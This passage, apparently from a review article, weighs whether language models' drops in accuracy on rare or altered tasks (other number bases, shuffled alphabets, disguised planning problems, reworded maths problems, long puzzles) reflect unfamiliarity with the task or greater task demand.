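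The objection is stronger for task frequency. McCoy and colleagues found similar proportions of the Pig Latin versions in C4 and the Pile, so the counts don't depend much on which public collection they search. But developers also train on data that no public collection contains. GPT-4o wrote out its letter mappings when it decoded but not when it encoded, which Musawi and Lu took as a sign that its training had concentrated on decoding. If so, a count of web pages would miss much of GPT-4o's practice with ciphers. Such errors would usually make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is, but they can also put particular shifts in the wrong order, which may have happened with rot-1 and rot-13.

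Thomas Griffiths co-wrote all five papers by McCoy, Prabhakar, Zhang and Cheng and their colleagues, and Thomas McCoy co-wrote four of them. The main independent support for the effect of output probability on ciphers comes from Musawi and Lu, whose results are based on 50 texts.

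## Rare versions of familiar tasks

To test whether a model relies on its training data, researchers often take a task it does well, change a rule or the wording, and measure how far accuracy falls. The drop is evidence for the frequency explanation only if the altered task is no more demanding than the original. Computing 7/5 × x + 31, for example, takes the same arithmetic as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit with 9/5 × x + 32. Many altered tasks are more demanding, because the solver also has to remember an exception, look something up or convert the answer. Researchers also need to know that the model understood the new rule, since a model that ignored it would fail however easy the altered task was.

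### Addition in other number bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks and tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in several bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 47 and 38 in base 9, a solver adds 7 and 8 to get fifteen, which is one nine and six, then writes 6 and carries 1. Adding 4, 3 and the carried 1 gives eight, so the answer is 86, whereas in base 10 it would be 85.

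Wu and colleagues tested whether the models understood each base by asking them which number comes next, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Base | Sums, direct answer | Sums, chain of thought | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% |

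Misunderstanding how base 9 works explains little of GPT-4's drop in accuracy on base-9 addition. When asked for the next number in base 9, GPT-4 was wrong 10% of the time. If it made errors at that rate in each of the two columns of a sum, it would still get about 81% of the sums right.

Extra demand is harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has one more digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. People who learned arithmetic in base 10 also need an extra step in every other base. To add 7 and 8 in base 9, for example, they recall that the sum is fifteen, then convert it to one nine and six.

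Comparing base 8 with base 9 avoids most of this problem. Both require the conversion, and two random digits produce a carry about 44% of the time in either. Base 9 is also closer to base 10. Yet GPT-4 scored 59 points higher in base 8, which is more common in text because programmers use it. With a chain of thought, the lead was still 22 points.

Solved examples in the prompt also narrowed the gap with base 10. With a chain of thought, 16 examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, and a single example raised it in base 8 from 60% to 97%. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained, but the examples didn't make the sums less demanding, so GPT-4 already had most of the necessary ability when it was failing without them.

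Accuracy also fell faster in the rarer bases as the numbers got longer. It dropped from 98% for two-digit numbers to 83% for four-digit numbers in base 10, and from 74% to 9% in base 16. Practice with the procedure, which is still an effect of task frequency, explains the slower decline in base 10 better than memorisation does. Wu and colleagues take the slower decline as a sign of memorisation, but a model is unlikely to have memorised many of the 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers.

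### Altered rules that add work

The other tasks differ in how much work the new rule adds. These are GPT-4's results with a chain of thought.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version | Check of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Finding the card that completes a set in the game SET | One attribute follows the opposite rule | 100% | 61% | 96% |
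| Naming a note in a famous melody | The melody is in another key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Working out what a Python program returns | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass directions turn by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |

The chess result is good evidence for the frequency explanation. The pieces move as they always do, so the altered version takes no extra steps, yet GPT-4 did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The card game is weaker evidence because the solver has to remember an exception for one attribute out of four. The melody result is also doubtful evidence because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a musician may recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

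PaLM-2 scored 91% on the rotated compass task and 84% on the usual one, so the rotation doesn't make the task harder for every model. GPT-4's 9% on the rotated version must reflect something about GPT-4, perhaps its training data.

The altered Python, which Wu and colleagues call ThonPy, imitates an unfamiliar language by counting positions from 1. This is normal in MATLAB and R, but a solver who thinks in Python has to adjust every position. GPT-4 did worse in ThonPy at writing programs as well as at running them. On the 53 problems where an ordinary Python solution would fail in ThonPy, its success rate at writing programs fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. Results from a real but rarely used language would be harder to interpret, because such a language usually differs from Python in many ways at once, and some of those differences may make programs longer.

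Wu and colleagues did not test people. They suggest that people could adapt to the new rules if they had enough time.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string changes and makes the same change to another. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people turn i j k l into i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their analogy tasks, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems.

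Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reciting similar puzzles from its training data, and tested it with a made-up alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell made a similar objection in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) and extended the work in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Each prompt listed an alphabet in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters were out of place, or in which symbols replaced the letters. For example, if b and u have traded places, a u c d becomes a u c e.

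Three GPT models and 263 people attempted the problems. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger, especially with symbols. On the most complex problems, people got only 26% right and the models 8% to 20%, so the alphabet made little difference.

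In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to the first of Lewis and Mitchell's papers. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to find each letter's position in a list by counting precisely, which language models do badly. The models might therefore understand the analogy but answer wrongly because they miscount.

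To test this, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One problem used an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n. The string q a h v became q a h m, and the solver had to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 ran code to find that m comes two places after v, and correctly answered k w b t. With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse. With code, it did equally well on a newly invented alphabet, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation.

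The weakness of this experiment is that the two versions differed in more than the code. The researchers told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of thought, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning and not the counting. Counting also seems unnecessary for many of the simplest problems, since a solver who needs the letter after d can find d in the list and copy the next one. In their later paper, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models for the next or previous letter in each made-up alphabet, and the models usually answered correctly.

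One detail does favour the counting explanation. On problems that extended a sequence in steps of two, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong, and it ran code to measure the step only on the one it got right.

Much of the disagreement is about whether looking up a letter's place is part of reasoning by analogy. Either way, the shuffled version requires the lookup. The usual alphabet doesn't, because people and models know its order by heart. Frequent exposure lets a model skip this step, just as it lets a model recall which letter J stands for in rot-13. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the GPT models relied on a memorised alphabet, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could find the rule.

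Lewis and Mitchell's other test is clearer because the altered versions need no lookup. The solver completes a three-by-three grid of digits, such as one with the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5, and 6 6 followed by a blank. In one variant the blank can be anywhere in the grid, and in another, symbols replace the digits.

| Solver | Original grids | Blank in a random place | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
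| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points but didn't make the task harder for people. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions, so it had understood the format. Rarity may not be the only cause of the drop. When the blank comes last, the answer is simply the next item in the text, which suits a system that processes text from left to right. Replacing the digits with symbols also made the grids more unusual, but hardly affected GPT-4's score. Neither side in this dispute tested reasoning models.

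### Planning problems with disguised names

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which the solver moves blocks to form required stacks. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes versions that replace the names of the actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. In one disguised problem, printed in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), picking up a block becomes "attack". A solver can attack an object only if conditions named Province, Planet and Harmony hold, and the object is then in a state named Pain. A conventional planning program treats the original and disguised versions as identical because it ignores what the names mean.

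Early models almost never solved the disguised problems, known as Mystery Blocksworld. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 and a version of it trained to follow instructions found the best plan for at most 8 of 600 problems. The paper suggests that the models relied on the meanings of the words instead of reasoning about the rules.

The reasoning model o1-preview did much better, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). It solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. It also solved 94% of ordinary problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, and 52% of the disguised versions. Language models are therefore not limited to the near-zero scores of earlier models, but o1-preview still lost more than 40 percentage points when the names changed.

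Frequency does not explain all of that remaining gap. Ordinary names help any solver who knows what they mean, because they make it obvious that a block under another block can't be picked up. With disguised names, the solver has to check every condition against the list of rules, which takes more attention even though the plan has the same number of steps. Random strings probably also split into more tokens. Misleading words can cause failures unrelated to planning. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter stopped its response to one disguised problem, with a "medium" rating for dangerous content.

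Thinking-token counts don't help much in measuring cognitive demand here, because the number of tokens o1-preview used on ordinary Blocksworld problems did not follow the amount of search each problem required.

### Rare words in the same grammar

A milder change keeps the rule and replaces the words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) does this with an existing grammar test made of sentence pairs, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher log probability. White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs for each of 67 constructions at three levels of word frequency. Words in the rarest group occur roughly once per 6 million to 60 million words of ordinary text.

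All seven base models (models with no training after pretraining) assigned lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. But their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the most common words to the rarest. A rare word lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair, so their ranking can stay the same.

The effect of rare words varied widely between constructions. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, and by this measure rare words lowered accuracy on one type of passive by about 15 points. To reject "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", a model has to know that "loll" doesn't take an object. Accuracy fell by about 18 points on a construction that depends on knowing the gender of nouns such as "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun). On some constructions where a word's ending shows the answer, rare words made the models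 slightly more accurate, perhaps because common words have misleading associations.

People had similar trouble with rare words. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs. On the constructions where the models got worse, the speakers couldn't decide on 15.6% of pairs with common words and 32.5% of pairs with the rarest. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. On the constructions where the models were stable, people's accuracy stayed near 98%. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three people got right, the models' drop on the affected constructions shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

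This pattern fits the earlier results on factual recall. Rare words make a grammar item harder when it requires knowing a particular word, but make little difference when knowing the rule is enough. However, the frequencies come from general word counts, not from the models' training data.

### Reworded problems that people also get wrong

If a model solves one version of a problem and fails a nearly identical one, critics often conclude that it matches patterns instead of reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models to see whether people behave differently. In one problem, Ali turns on the stove with soup on it, and the solver chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on the table, so it gets colder.

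People got 71% right overall and made mistakes on the same kinds of wording as the models did. 79% of people chose "colder" when coffee was on the table, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. When a second group of 70 people saw the same questions again, those who had answered one wrongly tended to repeat the mistake, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Across 22 groups of problems, difficulty for people correlated at 0.89 with difficulty for Gemma 4 12B, the model that most resembled them. The strongest models made fewer of these mistakes, with DeepSeek-R1 getting 90% right and GPT-5.2 getting 87%.

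Word frequency doesn't account for the resemblance between people's answers and the models'. The resemblance barely changed when Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the three-word sequences in each problem were and how improbable GPT-2 found the text. But both controls measure wording, and the relevant frequency may be how often the situation is described. People often write about turning on a stove and heating what is on it, and seldom about turning on a stove while the food sits elsewhere. A model that learned the usual outcome would make these mistakes even if the words were equally common.

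The study shows why a drop in performance after rewording can't by itself distinguish models from people. It also shows that comparing models with people can prove only so much, since people are more familiar with some situations than others too.

### Comparing the two versions fairly

A tester who has both the familiar and the rare version of a task should first rate the demand of each, for example with Zhou and colleagues' rubrics, leaving out the atypicality scale. The chess task with swapped pieces would get the same ratings as the usual one. The task with the shuffled alphabet would probably rate higher for attention than its familiar version.

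The next step is to give both versions to people. Suppose they scored 95% on ordinary addition and 90% in base 9. Raw percentages are misleading near 100%, so it is better to compare the log-odds of a correct answer, log(P / (1 − P)). Under the Rasch formula, the log-odds for two items differ by their difference in difficulty. People's log-odds would fall by about 0.7, from 2.9 to 2.2, while those of GPT-4 with a chain of thought fell by about 4.5, from 4.0 to −0.5. Most of that drop would then be specific to GPT-4. People also have more practice in base 10, so their drop probably overstates the extra demand of base 9.

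Testing people can't reveal a demand that applies only to language models, such as filling a blank in the middle of a text. To test for one, the tester can give a model a tool that performs only the suspected step, such as finding a letter's place in a list. A tool that solves the whole problem would hide any difference between the familiar and rare versions. The model without the tool should have the same instructions and the same freedom to write out its reasoning, which the GPT-4 comparison lacked.

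The tester should also include a version that is rarer but easier than the familiar task, as rot-2 is compared with rot-13. For addition, the rule could be to ignore every carry, so that 47 + 38 becomes 75. Hardly anyone adds this way, but it takes fewer steps than ordinary addition. If a model can explain the rule but does worse on these sums than on ordinary ones, extra demand can't be the reason.

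## Multi-step problems: the number of steps or their familiarity

A school word problem or a logic puzzle takes several steps, and a model can fail at any of them. The simplest demand model assumes that each of n steps fails with the same probability e, that failures are independent, and that the answer is right only if every step is right. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

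This is the calculation used earlier for the letters of a cipher word, applied to a whole problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a proof under the same assumptions. With an error rate e of 0.01 per step, a model solves about 90% of 10-step problems, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that its accuracy falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the formula for n, the length of the longest problem a model can solve at a given success rate. For a rate of 50%, n = log(0.5) / log(1 − e), so cutting e from 0.01 to 0.001 extends the length from 69 steps to 693. A small improvement per step can therefore make a large difference on long problems.

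### When some steps are familiar and others are not

The formula gives every step the same chance of failure. If a model instead fails 1% of familiar steps and 20% of unfamiliar ones, it solves a problem with 20 familiar steps 82% of the time. A problem with six familiar steps and four unfamiliar ones is half as long, but the model solves it only 39% of the time (0.99^6 × 0.8^4). Ranking the two problems by number of steps would therefore get their order of difficulty wrong.

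A smooth fall in accuracy as problems get longer doesn't prove that length is the cause. Suppose a model has never learned 5% of the kinds of step that a tester uses, and always fails on those but makes no errors on the rest. A problem made of n randomly chosen steps avoids the unlearned kinds with probability 0.95^n, so the model's average accuracy would follow the same curve as that of a model that errs at random on 5% of all steps.

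The tester can distinguish these two models by giving both models each problem several times. The model that makes random errors would solve any 14-step problem on about half of its attempts. The model with gaps in its training would solve about half of the 14-step problems every time and never solve the rest.

### Problems as computation graphs

To count steps, an analyst has to decide what a step is. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents each problem as a *computation graph*, in which each value is a point and arrows lead to it from the values used to calculate it. A simplified graph for 7 × 49 starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a final digit of 3 and a carry of 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and writing the 3 after 34 gives 343.

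That graph has nine values. Its longest chain of operations runs through 63, 6, 34 and 343, so its *depth* is 4. The *average parallelism* is the number of values divided by the depth, here 2.25, which is roughly how many values a solver handles at each stage.

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on long multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and a task of picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. Accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest, and also fell as parallelism rose. GPT-4 scored 59% on multiplications of two three-digit numbers.

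After further training on about 1.8 million multiplications of limited size, including three digits by three, GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes. It failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. The extra training removed most of the difficulty of three-digit multiplication without changing the number of steps it takes. The failure on larger problems fits both explanations, because those problems had more steps and were unlike anything in the extra training.

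To measure how familiar the steps were, Dziri and colleagues searched the extra training data for pieces of each solution. Each piece was a value in the graph that the model wrote out, together with all the calculations leading to it. In the graph for 7 × 49, the piece for 34 consists of 7 × 9 = 63, the carry of 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34. A training problem such as 7 × 149 contains the same piece. They grouped the pieces by depth and found that, in both multiplication and the list task, pieces from problems the model got right were significantly more common in the training data than pieces from problems it got wrong.

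Dziri and colleagues conclude that models match parts of solutions they have seen instead of working the problem out. But some of the difference in counts between right and wrong answers may come from the way they counted. They searched the training data for pieces of the solution that the model wrote, and a piece containing a mistake, such as 7 × 9 = 56, can't match any correct training solution, nor can anything calculated from it. Wrong answers would therefore tend to have lower counts even if the model made mistakes at random. Counting pieces of the *correct* solution would avoid this problem, because that count doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

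They also found that a wrong step did not always lead to a wrong answer. On multiplications of four digits by two, a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed a written solution with at least one error. Under the independent-step formula, all of these would be failures. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised many multiplications from its pretraining corpus. Memorisation is unlikely to cover many of the 810,000 possible multiplications of this size, so approximate rules like the ones Nikankin and colleagues found may be a better explanation.

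### Two-step factual questions

To answer "Which river flows through the city where Dante was born?", a solver has to recall that Dante was born in Florence and that the Arno flows through Florence. If a model recalls each fact 90% of the time and the two steps are independent, it should answer correctly 81% of the time. But a model trained on many texts that mention both Dante and the Arno might answer without recalling that he was born in Florence. Its success would then depend on how often Dante and the Arno appear together in its training data.

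*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) found that such shortcuts were linked to how often the two entities occurred together in Wikipedia and Dolma. One of the models it tested, GPT-J, was trained on the Pile, so these counts are only a proxy for frequency in its training data. The proxy is probably reasonable, since the rates in Wikipedia and Dolma had a correlation of 0.74.

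*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) uses 45,595 pairs of one-step and two-step prompts to test whether a model internally recalls the unstated middle step, such as Florence in a question about the river that flows through Dante's birthplace. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tries to remove shortcuts from the questions. A model might have seen Dante and the Arno together in training, or it might name a famous river whenever a question asks for a river. Removing shortcuts is difficult when the pretraining corpus is secret, because researchers can't check which facts appeared together.

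Researchers can get around this by inventing facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models learned made-up facts in extra training and then had to answer two-step questions without a chain of thought. They failed completely when the two facts had been in separate training documents. Llama 3 8B got some of the questions right when both facts were in the same document or in the prompt.

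Each question needed two steps in every version, so the difference came from whether the model had seen the facts together. The independent-step formula also fails here, because it predicts that a model that has learned both facts will often combine them. This result applies to immediate answers, since a model that can write "Florence" first has only two one-step questions to answer. Facts learned in brief extra training may also be harder to combine than facts seen in many contexts during pretraining.

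### Names, numbers and clauses in school mathematics

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, changing the names, the numbers or both. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Changing the names made little difference to accuracy, and changing the numbers lowered it more.

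Neither change adds steps to the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues also kept the numbers in ranges close to the originals and checked that the models could still do the arithmetic. Contamination could explain part of the drop, since 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new versions. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Another possible cause is that the original problems were written with convenient numbers, such as a 60-minute phone call, and random draws from the same range produce fewer round ones.

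Mirzadeh and colleagues then changed the number of clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model must calculate the price of a 60-minute call. A longer version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10.

| Version of the problem | Answer | Operations needed |
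|---|---|---|
| One price throughout | $36 | 1 |
| Price cut after 10 minutes | $31 | 4 |
| Second price cut after 25 minutes | $24 | 7 |
| Discount on bills over $10 | $18 | 9 |

Accuracy fell with each added clause, and each drop was larger than the last. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that this supports pattern matching over formal reasoning, because the number of steps rises only roughly linearly. They acknowledge that a clause isn't exactly one step.

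The faster fall is evidence against the idea that steps fail independently at a fixed rate. If e were 0.03, the four versions above would have accuracies of 97%, 89%, 81% and 76%, so each clause would lower accuracy slightly less than the one before. But the faster fall doesn't show that familiarity is the cause, because Raju and Netrapalli's threshold formula can also produce an accelerating fall, however familiar the steps are. Problems with many conditions are probably rarer in training data than short ones, so the clause results fit both explanations.

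In a final test, the problems contained a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's were a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but models such as o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% in the worst case. The arithmetic is unchanged, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained few problems with irrelevant details. However, ignoring a distraction takes attention, so the altered problems may be harder for people too.

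### Long solutions to one puzzle, early failures in another

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

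Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave these two puzzles and two others to reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle, but the number of moves required at that size differed between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, yet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. With ten disks it made about 100 correct moves before its first error, while in River Crossing it never got past the fourth move.

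If Claude solved the 31-move puzzle 97% of the time and errors were independent across moves, its error rate would be about 0.1% per move and it would solve the 11-move puzzle 99% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models seldom see them in training. They add that researchers can't easily say which problem is harder for a model without knowing its training data.

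"The Illusion of Thinking" includes no count of how often Tower of Hanoi or River Crossing appears in training data, and its clearest example doesn't fit the familiarity explanation well. River Crossing closely resembles the old missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which usually has three of each and a boat for two. Claude failed at exactly that size, although the version with actors and agents may be unfamiliar.

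Moves are also harder to find in River Crossing than in the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, points out that a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a long solution is not necessarily difficult. In River Crossing, the solver has to find a combination of passengers that is safe in the boat and on both banks, so a fair step count would include several checks for each crossing.

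Lawsen also objected that Shojaee and colleagues had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and had scored the models as failing them. They dropped those sizes in a revised version but replied that the models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs.

The other objection was that the models may have run out of space or stopped early to save it. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13. Most models failed before nine disks, and Lawsen argues that they cut their answers short, citing one output that gave the reason "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, whereas the moves would all be correct if a model had merely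 stopped early.

In Lawsen's test, several models were very accurate at writing a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, but Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Writing the program may also be the more familiar task. Shojaee and colleagues note that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

Two further experiments by Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models fail at carrying out the solution. Giving them the procedure in the prompt did not help with either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, so not knowing the method can't be the main cause. Random word choice doesn't explain the failures either, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at eight disks with the temperature at zero, while at the usual setting it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles.

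Later re-runs partly settled the dispute by showing that lack of space is unlikely to explain the failures at around eight disks. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time so that it didn't need to write a long answer, but it still failed consistently at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answers were cut off in its tests of up to eight disks.

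Results on River Crossing were different when every puzzle was solvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with a boat for four and up to 100 pairs, the largest of which take about 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which takes far fewer moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that the smaller boat leaves very few valid solutions. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across.

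Rarity alone can't explain this, because few people write out a crossing of 100 pairs. The result also means the number of moves is a poor measure of demand, and the amount of search each move requires would be a better one. The sample is small, with ten attempts per size and a single model.

### Depth and plausibility in the same sentences

The puzzles differ from one another in several ways at once. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) varied structure and familiarity separately to measure the effect of each and whether one changes the other. They used sentences with nested clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has a nesting depth of 1, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has a depth of 2.

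The test has 30 plausible sentences and 30 implausible ones at each depth from 1 to 6. In the implausible ones, the nouns do unexpected things, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The model is asked, for example, what the waiter did and who seated him. Implausible sentences should be no harder for a model that only follows the grammar.

DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested with and without long chains of thought. Without long chains of thought, average accuracy fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6, depending on the model. Averaged over the three models, plausible and implausible sentences were about equally hard at depths 1 and 2. A gap between them appeared at depth 3 and reached more than 9 points at depth 6.

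Claude's results on the easiest questions, about who did what, show the pattern most clearly.

| Depth | Plausible, no chain of thought | Implausible, no chain of thought | Plausible, chain of thought | Implausible, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
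| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without a chain of thought, Claude's score fell 18 points on plausible sentences and 52 on implausible ones as depth rose from 1 to 6. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models rely more on meaning as the grammar gets harder. Measured in log-odds, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grows from about 0.5 at depth 2 to 1.8 at depth 4, then stays roughly level. At depth 1, both scores are too near the ceiling to give a reliable figure. Depth and plausibility therefore interact, but only over part of the range.

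The accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences depends heavily on the kind of question. Without a chain of thought, plausibility raised the three models' average accuracy by 27.6 points on questions about what someone did, but by only 1.8 on questions that describe an entity instead of naming it. On questions about consequences, accuracy was higher for implausible sentences, at 20.4% against 14.8%. The paper's main figure, a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, is hard to reconcile with its averages. When the questions are grouped into easy, medium and hard, Claude's gap exceeds 10 points in only 4 of the 18 combinations of depth and group.

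Madhusudan and colleagues did not measure how often the pairings in their sentences, such as a mailman seating a waiter, occur in any corpus, but they cite earlier research finding that word pairs that occur together more often seem more plausible. Two features of their design make it hard to separate familiarity from demand. Deeply nested clauses are rare in ordinary text, so adding depth makes a sentence both more demanding and less familiar. The implausible sentences also use different words from the plausible ones, including awkward strings such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", which may be harder for any reader to parse.

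A test of people could have shown this, but the human study had only 24 volunteers, each of whom saw one sentence, and it used only one sentence of each kind at each depth from 1 to 4. Average human accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% to 39% and then rose to 72% at depth 4, which probably reflects the particular sentences more than their depth.

On the easy questions at depth 6, chains of thought shrank Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3. For Gemini and DeepSeek, however, they helped more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. Even with chains of thought, Claude got only about 60% of the hardest questions right at depth 6, and it did slightly better on the implausible sentences.

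### Longer tasks in 2026

Reasoning models from 2026 still do worse on longer problems, but the independent-step formula predicts their results poorly, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine scalable puzzles, includes GPT-5 Pro among its models, and still describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi as the number of disks grows.

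Much of the other evidence comes from *agents*, which are models that carry out a task by using software over many steps. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models succeeded on 76.3% of short tasks and 50.5% of long ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If long tasks are about four times as long, the formula predicts that it would solve 33% of them (0.758^4), but it solved 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that a model tends to persist with a wrong step instead of correcting it. But the same calculation for the ten-model average gives about 34%, well below the actual 50.5%, so Qwen3 30B may not be typical.

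*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measures how often a model completes each segment of a task alone, then multiplies those rates to predict success on the whole chain, instead of assuming that all steps are equally hard. The prediction therefore accounts for unfamiliar segments without anyone having to identify them. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single segments on average, which predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference is due to scoring, because a chain can pass without repeating every check on its earlier segments. The rest seems to be due to the model's ability to cope with mistakes.

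A model that can recover from errors need not fail on very long tasks. Dziri and colleagues' proof includes a chance c that a wrong partial result becomes correct again at any step. Accuracy on very long problems then tends toward a limit of at most c / (c + e), where e is the chance of an error at each step. If e is 0.05 and c is 0.001, the limit is at most 2%. If the model repairs its mistakes often enough to raise c to 0.15, the limit is at most 75%. Two models with the same error rate per step could therefore differ widely in accuracy on the same long problems.

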